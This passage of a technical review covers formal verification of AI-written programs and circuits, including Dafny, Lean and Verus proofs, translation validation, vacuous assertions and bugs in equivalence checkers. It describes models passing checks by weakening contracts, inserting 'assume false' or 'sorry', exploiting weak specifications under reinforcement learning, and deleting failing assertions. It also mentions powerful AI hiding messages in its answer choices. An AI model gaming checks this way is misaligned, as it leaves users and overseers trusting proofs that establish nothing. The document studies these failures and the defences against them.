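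Scarce training data could explain the syntax errors, since Verus is newer than Dafny and has fewer published programs. But Dafny is also rare, with about 120,000 files found in a GitHub search by Breen and colleagues, compared with 400 million in Python. Models still did fairly well in Dafny, probably because its solver fills in most of the proof.

In Lean, the model has to supply more of the steps itself. Gemini 3 Flash often cited lemmas that don't exist. Searching the library can prevent this error, but Yao added the search tool together with other changes, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. Raising the number of calls from 10 to 50 increased the score by about 35 percentage points.

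The gap in the 2025 scores therefore largely reflected how fluently models wrote each language in a few attempts. The best current models have mostly closed it for small programs. When Serbanuta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write Verus proofs for the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs, it failed on only one.

### Optimized code checked against the original program

A slow but trusted version of a program can serve as the specification for a faster one. *Translation validation* checks a rewritten program against its original. The tool Alive2 does this for LLVM's intermediate representation, the form in which compilers such as Clang optimize code. It turns both programs into formulas, and a solver searches for an input on which the new program does something the original doesn't permit.

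The method resembles a miter, but like the multiprocessor proof it checks refinement instead of equality, because C and LLVM leave some behaviour undefined. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give the rule for each input:

- If the original does something undefined, such as dividing by zero, the new program may do anything.
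- If the original returns *poison*, a meaningless value that can result from an overflow, the new program may return any value but must not do anything undefined.
- If the original returns an ordinary value, the new program must return the same one and must not do anything undefined.

*LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024) applied Alive2 to code written by GPT-4. The model had to *vectorize* 149 loops in C, which means rewriting them so that one instruction handles eight numbers at once. In one loop, a variable `s` grows by 2 on each pass and multiplies the next entry of an array. GPT-4's first version used the value 2 for all eight entries. Random tests exposed the mistake, and GPT-4's next version correctly used 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16.

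With up to 100 tries per loop, GPT-4 produced a version that passed the random tests for 125 of the 149 loops. Alive2 and some techniques that simplified its task then gave these results:

| Result for the 125 versions that passed the tests | Number |
|---|---|
| Proved | 57 |
| Refuted | 37 |
| Undecided | 31 |

About 30% of the versions that passed the tests were wrong. In one case, the original loop reads from an array `c` only when a condition fails, while GPT-4's version always reads eight entries of `c`. These extra reads can be undefined behaviour, for instance if `c` is too short, but they may have no visible effect in a test. In some undecided cases the solver ran out of time or memory, and in others the code used instructions that Alive2 couldn't model.

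The 57 proofs hold only if the number of passes through the original loop is a multiple of eight and the arrays do not overlap in memory. If the arrays overlap, the original loop may use a value it wrote on the previous pass, while the vectorized version has already read the old value.

Alive2 also checked only one pass of each vectorized loop. Suppose GPT-4 had started with the correct values 2 to 16 but then added 2 instead of 16 to each for the next pass. The first eight results would be right and the next eight wrong, so the vectorized code would still pass this check. Random tests would catch that mistake, but they could miss one that showed up more rarely.

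Liao and colleagues use Lean to avoid such limits. Their system, Trivet, splits a refinement theorem into cases and proves the routine ones automatically. A language model tries to prove the rest and, in parallel, searches for a counterexample. On 148 LLVM code transformations, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Some proofs cover integers of every width, and others cover any number of loop iterations, though only for a restricted class of loops. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 valid transformations that had fixed widths and no loops, and timed out on the other ten.

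Some work on low-level code still relies on tests alone. *SuperCoder* (2025) trained a model to rewrite assembly, the readable form of machine instructions. The model's programs passed the tests 95.0% of the time and ran on average 1.46 times as fast as code from the compiler gcc at a high optimization setting. Since 37 of the 125 GPT-4 loops that passed their tests were wrong, the share of correct SuperCoder programs could be well below 95%.

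In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to prove in Lean that its faster function equals the original on every input. GPT-5.6 Sol did this for 156 of 189 small functions. The median speed-up over all 189 was 12%, but a few were much larger. One original function found the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying every combination, which takes about $2^n$ steps for an increasing list of $n$ numbers. The agent's version fills in a table in about $n^2$ steps and ran more than 4,000 times as fast on the test inputs.

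The team also had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean and then optimize them. The agents produced 92 faster functions with proofs, which made the Lean applications about 12% faster on average. The optimized applications still ran at roughly a seventh of the speed of the original programs. The proofs cover only the optimizations within Lean, and the team relied on tests to check the translation into Lean.

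### Rules that protect the contract

A model could also pass by changing what it has to prove, or by telling the verifier to assume the result. Benchmarks guard against several shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Why the verifier accepts it | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the postcondition with `true` | Any result satisfies it | Compare the contract with the original, or let the model edit only the gaps |
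| Write `assume false` in Dafny or Verus | Anything follows from a false assumption | Reject files that contain such commands |
| Write `sorry` or add an axiom in Lean | Lean treats the theorem as established | List the axioms behind each proof and allow only standard ones |
| Redefine a term that the contract uses | The contract reads the same but requires less | Lock the definitions |
| Attach different executable code to a proved function | The proof covers code that never runs | Ban or screen for the commands that do this |

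Bursuc and colleagues inserted the model's answers into an untouched copy of the task and scanned them for known shortcuts. They also prepared for a model that opens a comment in one gap and closes it in another, which would comment out the contract in between, but no model did this.

AxDafny's agent requires every original `requires` and `ensures` line to remain in the finished file. A model could still weaken the specification by adding a precondition. If it added `requires a.Length == 0`, the binary search could return −1 every time and still pass. The final scoring of the competition problems prevents this by requiring the specification to be unmodified.

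Serbanuta and colleagues set the strictest rules. The theorem and all the generated Lean code around it must match the original byte for byte, the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and the team rechecks every proof from their main run in a clean copy of the project. Vero takes only the parts that the agent may edit and copies them into a fresh project. It also lets the agent object to a faulty task by proving that no program could satisfy the specification or that the reference code is wrong. Such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

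These rules don't help if the original contract is too weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model by rewarding it when Dafny accepted its programs. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit contracts that didn't capture the intended task. After Tan removed tasks with such contracts and let the model revise its answers during training, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

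## Specifications written by the model

Tan's model exploited weak contracts that came with its tasks. A model that writes both the contract and the program has even more freedom, because its contract determines what has to be proved. The same applies to circuits when a model writes the assertions for a checker to prove. In both cases, a successful proof shows that two pieces of the model's own work are consistent with each other.

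### Three levels of verification

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" rate mixes up three questions:

1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the program's postcondition refer to the stated specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, it could look like this:

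```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int)
{
  m in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The predicate `MaxCorrect` is a good specification because it requires the result to be in the list and no entry to be larger. The method `Max` is wrong because it always returns 0. Dafny still accepts the file, since `Max` has no `ensures` line constraining its result. The program passes at the first level but fails at the second.

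Adding `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)` connects the method to the specification, so Dafny rejects the program. But a model can get the program accepted again by weakening the predicate to `m >= 0`. For the list 5, 3, 7, the method still returns 0, which satisfies the new postcondition. The program now passes at the second level and fails only at the third.

A short script can check the second level by looking for at least one postcondition that names a predicate or function from the specification file. Vempaty and colleagues ran it on the output of a pipeline by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in which a model writes Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. They generated ten programs with Claude Opus 4.7 for each problem in three sets of Python exercises.

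| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Dafny accepted 1,625 programs on HumanEval, but at least 355 of them (22%) failed HumanEval+, a stricter version of the benchmark's tests. For most of these programs, verification established little more than that the code was well formed and would finish running.

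The 1.9% is a poor measure of what Opus 4.7 can do, because the pipeline never requested postconditions. The model followed the worked example in the pipeline's prompt, which has no postconditions but has a main program full of `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

The script can also reject a good contract. If a method should double its input, `ensures r == 2 * x` is a complete specification, but it fails at the second level because it uses no named predicate. The share of programs with any postcondition is therefore the fairer measure, though it is still only about one in ten at best.

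Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, rejects every component that fails the second-level check. It still has a model write the specification, so the third level remains open. They tested it on two sets of Rust problems:

| Problems | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

Weak specifications are the obvious explanation for the failures, because a program that provably meets a correct specification should pass every test. The failures could also come from the translation into Rust, mistakes in the tests, or programs that ran too slowly, and the paper doesn't separate these causes.

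The contracts were probably wrong more often than the test failures suggest. Of the 1,316 programs for VeriContest problems that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) had contracts that also passed the team's comparison with the benchmark's contracts. Since the code in the other 781 cases had passed its tests, the model had most likely written working code and verified it against a wrong contract.

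### The equivalence score

In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) propose a way to test a contract without comparing it with a trusted one. Dafny already proves that the code satisfies the contract. Their *equivalence score* also requires a proof that the contract allows no result except the one the code returns.

Suppose a method `Max(a, b)` correctly returns the larger of two numbers, but its only postcondition is that the result is at least `a`. This program tests the contract:

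```
method CheckMaxSpec(a: int, b: int)
{
  var m: int := *;          // any number at all
  assume m >= a;            // that the postcondition allows
  var value := Max(a, b);
  assert value == m;        // must equal the method's result
}
```

Dafny can't prove the last line because the contract is too weak. If `a` is 1 and `b` is 2, the method returns 2, but the postcondition also allows 1. The pair therefore gets no score.

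Zeng and colleagues ran this test on older benchmarks whose contracts were supposed to be correct. The pass rate was 76% for DafnySynthesis, 61% for CloverBench and 43% for DafnyBench, which was not designed to have complete contracts. Of 50 expert-written programs from DafnySynthesis, 14 had wrong or ambiguous contracts or code, and the team could repair only eight.

A contract and its code can fail the test even when both are correct. The binary search contract above accepts any position that holds the key. In the array 5, 5, both positions are right answers for the key 5, so the contract allows a result that the code doesn't return, and the pair fails. A pair can also fail because Dafny doesn't find a proof that exists.

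A more serious problem with passing is that the code and the contract can match and both be wrong. If a model drops a term from the ones counter and writes a contract with the same term missing, the pair still scores as equivalent. The team saw a similar problem in its experiments, where GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching pairs on the newly generated problems, 2.65%, but these pairs often solved a simplified version of the task.

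Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which a model translates the contract back into English for the user to read. In the experiments, Claude 4 took the user's place and compared the translation with the original request. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the three models, passed both steps on 75.8% of CloverBench and on none of the new problems, even with four tries each. Current models would surely do better, but the score's weakness doesn't depend on the model.

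### Running a postcondition on wrong answers

Another way to find a weak postcondition is to test whether it rejects wrong outputs. *VeriContest* does this with Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false.

The wrong input–output pairs come from three sources. A language model writes five plausible but flawed solutions to each problem, a mutation-testing tool makes small changes to the correct solution, and a script alters correct outputs. A typical problem has about 270 correct pairs and 2,600 wrong ones. The postcondition should accept all the correct pairs and reject all the wrong ones.

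One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number isn't there. The original postcondition didn't require each position to be −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer −9, −8. A reader could easily miss this gap, because no sensible program would return those values. Post2Exe exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in the benchmark, or about 6%, after human experts had already reviewed the specifications for completeness.

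The test can pass a postcondition that accepts wrong answers if none of them are in the test's collection. Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions, and people had to review the rest, such as those that cover infinitely many values. The test also takes its correct answers from a trusted solution, and a user with a new problem doesn't have one.

Problems with several right answers are hard to check here too, because an output can differ from the trusted solution's and still be correct. Serbanuta and colleagues note that an earlier version of the benchmark had no test suites for 61 problems that need their own judging program.

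The benchmark also scores models on writing specifications from a plain-language description. The precondition must be provably equivalent to the reference, and the postcondition must pass the Post2Exe test or, where that isn't possible, a human comparison.

| Model (May 2026) | Correct code | Correct specification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% |
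| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% |

Given only the description, GPT-5.5 produced a correct specification, correct code and a valid proof together for 6.8% of problems, and no other model reached 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 later produced proofs for every problem, but Serbanuta and colleagues supplied the specifications, so that result doesn't measure how well a current model writes them.

### A request that never arrives

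Assertions for circuits often have the form "if this happens, then that must follow". Here is one for a circuit that answers requests:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) req |-> ##[1:3] ack);
```

An assertion might require `ack` to become 1 within one to three clock cycles whenever `req` is 1. If somebody has added an assumption that `req` is always 0, or a mistake elsewhere in the design keeps it at 0, no run can violate the assertion. A model checker will then prove it, even for a circuit that never sets `ack` to 1.

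Hardware engineers call this a *vacuous* proof. The word means something slightly different when it describes a specification that every implementation satisfies. Many circuits would violate this assertion, but this design never exercises it under these assumptions.

A tool can detect the problem by searching for a run in which `req` is 1. If there is none, the proof is vacuous. But the search covers only the "if" part of an assertion. The assertion "if `req` is 1, then `ack` is 0 or 1" passes this check if a request can occur, even though it would hold for any circuit.

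### Assertions that hold but catch little

FVEval, the 2024 benchmark by Kang and colleagues, shows how easily weak assertions can earn credit. In one of its three parts, a model writes 79 assertions from short English descriptions, and a tool compares each with an engineer's version. GPT-4o's assertions were equivalent to the engineer's 45.6% of the time. The figure rises to 58.2% with partial credit, which a model gets if its assertion implies the engineer's or is implied by it.

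One task asks for an assertion that data written to a queue is eventually read. GPT-4o left out the keyword `strong`. Without it, SystemVerilog allows the read to be delayed forever, so no run can violate the assertion. GPT-4o's answer still got partial credit because the reference assertion implies it, as any assertion implies one that can't fail.

In another part of FVEval, the model gets a design and has to write the assertion that is most important to verify. An answer counts as correct if the model checker proves it. For a circuit with four states, GPT-4o wrote that state 2 is always followed by state 0, 1 or 3. This is true, but it only rules out the circuit staying in state 2. The design picks the next state by comparing its inputs, and it could get every one of those choices wrong without violating the assertion. With five tries, GPT-4o had a 90% success rate on designs of this kind.

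Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (*From Language to Logic*, 2026) raised the scores on these designs with an agent that can search the design, run the model checker and revise its assertions. With the open model Qwen3.5-35B, the share of assertions proved rose from 43.2% to 82.0%. The agent also checks each proof for vacuity, which is an improvement on FVEval, but the assertion about state 2 would still pass this check because the circuit does reach that state.

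*HierSVA* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates assertions that 12 models wrote for 342 modules from BaseJump STL, an open-source library whose circuits have been used in several manufactured chips. The researchers checked the assertions for vacuity. To measure what the assertions catch, they planted small faults in each module and counted how many made an assertion fail. They also measured the *formal core*, the part of the design that the proofs depend on.

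| Measure | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|
| Assertion files that compile | 67.1% |
| Assertions proved non-vacuously | 82.1% |
| Assertions proved only vacuously | 2.7% |
| Planted faults caught | 70.2% |
| Formal core covered | 36.2% |

Vacuous proofs were rare, at least for these models. Weak assertions were the bigger problem. Qwen 3.6 Max had the highest proof rate, 95.2%, but its assertions caught 70.4% of the faults. GPT-5.5 had a proof rate of 76.8%, and its assertions caught 84.5%. Coverage also fell as modules contained more layers of other modules, from 75.5% at the bottom of the hierarchy to 5.9% near the top.

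In a smaller experiment with five models, up to seven rounds of revision using the checker's feedback raised the proof rate by 21.1 percentage points on average and the share of faults caught by 10.6. But fault detection rose and fell between rounds. When an assertion failed, the models tended to delete or weaken it until the proof succeeded, which sometimes removed the condition that had been catching faults.

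### Assertions copied from the design

Weakening a failed assertion is reasonable if the design is known to be right. Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026) base their method on that assumption in *Will AI mess my RTL?*. Their tool, SVApshot, has a model read an existing design and write assertions that describe what it currently does. If the checker finds a counterexample, the model revises the assertion, up to five times. The assertions that remain form a snapshot of the design, which engineers can check again after an AI system or a person has changed the code.

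The team asked Claude 4 Sonnet to reorganize a module that decides which of two units may use the memory system. When the module is idle and only one unit requests access, the original connects that unit directly to the output. The reorganized version made this connection in the wrong state, so an assertion from the snapshot failed. A snapshot cost about half a euro on average.

A snapshot's protection depends on its coverage, which ranged from 39% to 100% with GPT-4.1 mini on 14 modules. Snapshots caught bugs in two demonstrations, one using a bug planted by hand, but these don't give a detection rate. If a change should preserve all behaviour, an equivalence check against the old version is stronger. A snapshot is more useful when some behaviour should change, because engineers can keep the assertions about the rest, and a failed assertion points to the part that broke.

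Homs and colleagues state that their method doesn't verify the original design, and the faulty ones counter shows why it can't. A model might write the correct assertion that the input 110 gives 2. The circuit gives 0, so the checker returns a counterexample and the repair step changes the expected output to 0. The snapshot now contains a proved assertion that describes the bug, and any later version that fixes the bug will fail the check.

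### Assertions from a description and a buggy design

Outside such a snapshot, a model should base its assertions on the description of the circuit's purpose. Often it also sees the design, and then it may write assertions that match the code instead. Nie and colleagues tested this with 28 bugs, seven from the library's history and 21 that a model had planted. They gave each of the 12 models a buggy module and a correct description, with instructions to follow the description. They then ran the assertions on both the buggy and the correct module.

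In 211 cases the assertions could run on both the buggy and the correct module. At least one assertion failed on the buggy module in 184 of these cases (87%), but at least one also failed on the correct module in 122 (58%). Many of the apparent detections could therefore come from wrong assertions.

An engineer wants a set of assertions that fails on the buggy module and holds on the correct one. Based on the totals, this happened in between 62 and 89 of the 211 cases (29% to 42%). In at most 27 cases, the set accepted both versions, so it either missed the bug or copied it. With these models, false alarms were much more common than assertions that repeated the design's mistake.

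That result was obtained with an explicit instruction to ignore the code and a description that experts had written or reviewed. A model that has only the code, or that is allowed to revise an assertion until it is proved, has much less protection against copying the bug.

### Assertions written before the design

The copying problem disappears if the assertions exist before the code does. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* describes a framework that works this way:

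1. A model reads the description and writes assertions about details such as timing, resets and unusual inputs.
2. The framework translates the assertions back into English and adds them to the description.
3. The model writes the design from the longer description.
4. A model checker tests the design against the assertions. If one fails, the model examines the counterexample and decides whether to change the design, the description or the assertion.

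The team scored the final designs with each benchmark's own tests, which neither the model nor its assertions could influence. The table shows how often a single design by GPT-5.4 passed these tests for modules from a floating-point unit and from OR1200, an open-source processor.

| | Floating-point unit (9 tasks) | OR1200 (38 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| With assertions added to the description | 22.2% | 45.9% |
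| With one round of checking and repair as well | 43.3% | 62.6% |

The model's own assertions contained useful information, even though it wrote them from the description alone. One likely reason is that writing them forces the model to decide details that the description leaves vague. For each of five RTLLM tasks, ten designs generated from the original description behaved in four to nine different ways. After the full procedure, all ten designs for each task behaved the same way and passed the official tests.

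As with Khosh Solat and colleagues' matching answers, the assertions and the design can agree and still be wrong, because both can be based on the same misreading of the description. In the fourth step, the model can also resolve a disagreement by changing a correct assertion to fit a wrong design.

The best protection is an assertion that describes the result in a different way from the code. One of the framework's examples is a circuit that divides a 16-bit number by an 8-bit one, shifting and subtracting bit by bit. The added description requires that

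$$\text{dividend} = \text{quotient} \times \text{divisor} + \text{remainder}, \qquad \text{remainder} < \text{divisor}$$

for any divisor except zero. If the tool computes the product at full width, exactly one quotient and one remainder satisfy both conditions, so together they are a complete specification for those inputs. They don't mention shifting or subtracting, and a slip in the circuit's bit handling is unlikely to have a counterpart in them. In the example, the model did make such a slip. It cut the partial remainder to eight bits before subtracting, and the model checker returned a counterexample.

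Division by zero has no defined result in arithmetic, and the original description doesn't specify one. If the model sets the quotient to zero, it will probably do so in both the assertion and the circuit, and the proof will succeed even if the rest of the chip is designed for a different value.

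## What a passed check leaves undetermined

A model that misreads a description can write the same mistake into both the specification and the design. People can prevent this by writing the specification themselves. Some AI safety researchers argue that nobody then needs to trust the model, because a proof that its output meets the specification is enough reason to accept it.

### The case for accepting proved output

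Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make this argument for AI systems of any ability in *Provably safe systems*. An AI may write the program and its proof, but not the proof-checker, and people control the specification. Finding a proof can be extremely hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. A checker for the proof language Metamath has about 300 lines of Python, so a person can read all of it. An AI can't prove a false statement, however capable it is, so its motives don't affect whether a proof is valid.

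The idea builds on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in 1998. In this scheme, a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the receiving computer checks the proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general scheme. A specification defines which effects are acceptable, a *world model* describes how the AI's output affects its surroundings, and a verifier proves that the output meets the specification according to that model. One example is an AI that translates C programs into Rust. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model includes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

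For a chip, the argument depends on three premises:

1. The specification covers everything that matters about the design.
2. The checker works correctly, and its set-up asks the right question.
3. The manufactured chip behaves like the model that the checker analyzed.

### Two comparators with the same answers

Suppose a circuit compares a four-digit guess with a secret code, one digit per clock cycle. This version stops at the first difference:

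```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (start) begin i <= 0; done <= 0; end
  else if (!done) begin
    if (guess[i] != code[i]) begin equal <= 0; done <= 1; end
    else if (i == 3)         begin equal <= 1; done <= 1; end
    else i <= i + 1;
  end
```

This one always goes through all four digits:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (start) begin i <= 0; done <= 0; equal <= 1; end
  else if (!done) begin
    if (guess[i] != code[i]) equal <= 0;
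    if (i == 3) done <= 1;
    i <= i + 1;
  end
```

If the code is 7391, the two circuits behave as follows:

| Guess | Answer from both circuits | Cycles, first version | Cycles, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Different | 1 | 4 |
| 7000 | Different | 2 | 4 |
| 7300 | Different | 3 | 4 |
| 7390 | Different | 4 | 4 |
| 7391 | Equal | 4 | 4 |

The first version takes longer when more of the leading digits are right. Anyone who can time it can work out the four-digit code one digit at a time, with at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

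A check that compares the answers only when `done` becomes 1 accepts both the safe circuit and the one that leaks information by stopping early. Engineers check this way because a cycle-by-cycle comparison rejects designs that differ only by a harmless delay. The stricter comparison wouldn't reliably catch the leak either. If the reference were the circuit that stops early, the comparison would accept the leaky circuit and reject the safe one. A reference written in C has no clock cycles to compare.

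Matching the reference's outputs also doesn't determine a circuit's area, clock speed or power. FormalRTL's multipliers, for example, were large and slow. This is a smaller obstacle to accepting a model's design, because standard tools estimate area and speed for any circuit and an engineer can reject a bad one. Those estimates don't show whether the running time depends on secret data.

### Proofs of constant time

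The comparator's specification doesn't require the running time to be the same for every code. An ordinary assertion describes a single run, but this requirement would compare two. A tool can check it by placing two copies of the design side by side, as in a miter. Both copies receive the same guess but may have different codes, and the tool checks that their `done` signals always match.

For the version that stops early, a solver could return the guess 7000 with the codes 7391 and 8391, where the first copy takes two cycles and the second takes one. For the other version, the assertion holds for every guess and every pair of codes. The engineer has to leave `equal` out of the comparison because the answer is supposed to depend on the code, so somebody has to decide which information the circuit may reveal.

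*Iodine* (2019) turned constant-time execution of hardware into assertions that existing tools could check. Many of its test circuits ran in constant time for intricate reasons, and the proofs needed carefully chosen assumptions. The paper concludes that judging this property by reading the code is nearly impossible. *Solver-Aided Constant-Time Circuit Verification* (2021) presents Xenon, a tool that helps engineers understand a failed proof by listing the signals it could prove constant-time and the order in which the others stopped being constant-time. This order points towards the source of the problem.

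Such tools addressed a criticism in *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018), which found that the industry's security checks modelled where information flows in a circuit but not how long it takes. Proofs of this kind are still hard to apply to large designs, and *Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification* (2026) is one example of continuing research on the problem.

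A constant-time proof doesn't rule out leaks through power consumption. A chip uses energy whenever a wire changes value, so the power the second comparator draws could still depend on the code's digits. RTL doesn't describe power, so a proof about it needs another model.

### Excluded inputs and unspecified outputs

A specification can also leave part of a circuit's function open. For example, a circuit might receive a decimal digit as four bits and light the seven segments of a display. Four bits can represent 16 values, but only ten are digits. An engineer might assume that the other six never arrive, or might leave the outputs for them unspecified. In both cases, the circuit may light any of $2^7 = 128$ patterns for each of the six values, so $128^6 = 2^{42}$, or about 4.4 trillion, different functions meet the specification.

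Designers often leave a circuit's output unspecified for some inputs because this lets synthesis tools build a smaller circuit. This does little harm if the result is a strange pattern on a display, but an attacker may deliberately send such inputs to other circuits. For example, software can try to read an address that the manual marks as reserved. A design can pass the check and still contain an unwanted function in its unspecified behaviour.

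The simplest remedy is to define the missing outputs. If the specification requires a blank display for the six unused values, only one function satisfies it, though the circuit may need a few extra gates. When another circuit on the chip is supposed to prevent an input, the engineer can turn that assumption into an assertion about the other circuit and prove it. This doesn't work for inputs from outside the chip, because nobody can guarantee what will arrive.

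Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, proposes a stricter rule for powerful AI systems that might hide messages in their choice of answer. The verifier should require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. Where this is impractical, Ammann suggests limiting the number of choices. The display specification leaves the model 42 bits of choice until the specification defines the unused values.

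The stricter rule is hard to apply to circuits, because even a complete specification fixes only the function a circuit computes. The two comparators give the same output for every input, and so would many other circuits. A trusted synthesis program could remove the model's choices by rebuilding its circuit in a standard form, but if the reference is itself a circuit, the program could start from that and the model would be unnecessary. Engineers who already have a correct reference usually want the model to find a smaller or faster version, so they have to leave some design choices to it.

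### Security weaknesses in generated designs

In an early study, *All Artificial, Less Intelligence* (2024), Gadde, Kumar and colleagues measured how often model-written circuits had ten security weaknesses from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of known types of flaw. They wrote three tasks for each weakness and had four models answer each of the 30 tasks 500 times. A commercial model checker then tested the 60,000 designs against assertions about the weaknesses, and about 60% failed.

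One of the ten weaknesses is a comparison done in steps, as in the first comparator. For a circuit that receives a password in four blocks, 61% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's designs that compiled passed the check, compared with 21% of LLaMA's.

These models are now several generations old, so the figures don't describe current ones. The figures also don't show how many designs worked correctly but were insecure, because an ordinary functional error could make a design fail an assertion that targeted a weakness. Gadde and colleagues point out that designs that passed could still be functionally wrong.

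Some designs may have failed because the request was vague. One task asked for two registers, with the second treated as reserved, but didn't specify what reading the reserved register should return. The assertion required 0, so a design that returned the stored value failed.

That assertion is itself faulty as printed. It applies to writes as well as reads, so the paper's example of a passing design fails it. If a program reads a nonzero value from the first register and then writes to the second, the output still shows the first register's value, but the assertion requires 0. The team may have run a slightly different assertion. Gadde and colleagues warn that faulty properties can produce false passes and say they followed the four-eyes principle, which requires a second person to check the work.

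Functional tests are a poor way to find security flaws. The original post-quantum design passed its known-answer tests despite having four security flaws. Writing better specifications takes work, though. *VerilogLAVD* (2025) describes the usual process, in which engineers read the RTL, define security rules and write the matching assertions by hand.

Some systems give the model security knowledge while it writes the design. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a literature review, describes SecV, which looks up relevant CWE entries, and SecFSM, which does something similar for finite-state machines. According to the review, lists such as CWE often lack depth on circuit-level weaknesses.

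Models can also review finished designs, with mixed results. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026), a model identified the weakness in two designs but failed to repair either after several attempts. It also reported vulnerabilities in two modules that had no known weaknesses.

### Errors in equivalence checkers

Even with a good specification, the result depends on the checker. Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues, in *Who checks the checkers?*, tested three major commercial tools that compare RTL with a reference in SystemC, an extension of C++ for describing hardware. They built a program, Equifuzz, that works as follows:

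1. It generates a random SystemC program that takes no inputs and therefore always returns the same value.
2. It compiles and runs the program to find that value.
3. It writes a Verilog circuit that outputs the value directly.
4. It asks the checker whether the program and the circuit are equivalent. Any answer other than yes suggests a bug.

This procedure finds cases where the checker rejects a correct circuit, and the team could often use these to construct an incorrect circuit that the checker accepts. In their simplified example, a checker rejects a circuit that correctly outputs 2 for the program `1 + 1`, and its counterexample gives the program's result as 5. The team then submits a circuit that outputs 5, and the checker accepts it.

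Equifuzz found 16 bugs. Nine were *unsoundness* bugs, in which the checker reported an equivalence that didn't exist. The other seven were *incompleteness* bugs, in which it failed to confirm a real one.

| Checker | Accepted a wrong value | Accepted an invalid program | Failed to confirm a real equivalence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

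The vendors of the first two tools confirmed all 12 of their bugs, including seven of the nine unsoundness bugs. The third vendor had sent no confirmation by publication. Licence terms prevented the team from naming the tools.

One checker accepted a circuit that output the integer 1 where the program returned the floating-point number 1.0. The two have different bit patterns, and the tool's manual described a bit-by-bit comparison. Another checker converted −1 from a format with two fraction bits to an 8-bit whole number and got 252 instead of 255, because it kept the fraction bits.

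These results show that a formal checker can report equivalence where there is none, but they don't show how often this happens on real designs. Every bug needed a combination of at least two language features. The test programs had no inputs, so they hardly exercised the tools' main task of reasoning about all inputs at once. The tools could be more or less reliable at that task than these results suggest.

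A wrong design is unlikely to contain exactly the error that a checker overlooks. The risk is higher when a model keeps revising its design until the checker accepts it. Suppose the checker misreads the reference and rejects a correct circuit. It returns a counterexample with the wrong expected value, the model changes the circuit to produce that value, and the checker accepts the result. Equifuzz followed almost the same steps on purpose. FormalRTL's repair loop also works this way, although it uses an academic checker that wasn't among the three in the study.

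References in C or SystemC can cause trouble even when the checker reads them correctly, because some operations, such as signed integer overflow, have undefined results. Pardalos and colleagues hold that no circuit is equivalent to a program with undefined behavior, so they count it as a bug if a checker reports equivalence. Translation validation for compilers follows the opposite rule and lets the new program do anything where the original is undefined, so engineers need to know which rule their tool applies.

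### Independent checks and proof certificates

An engineer can guard against a faulty checker by running a second one that other people wrote, which will expose any error the two don't share. Simulating the finished circuit alongside the compiled reference takes less effort, and it would have caught both of the conversion errors above, since the compiled programs gave the right values.

A *proof certificate*, such as the log a SAT solver writes for an "unsatisfiable" result, removes the need to trust the solver. But it covers only the steps after the tool has translated the circuit and the reference into clauses for the solver. The two conversion errors were misreadings of SystemC, so a valid certificate could have accompanied both wrong results.

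Tegmark and Omohundro's 300-line checker has the same limit. It can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but a person or another program must check that the theorem describes the actual Verilog file.

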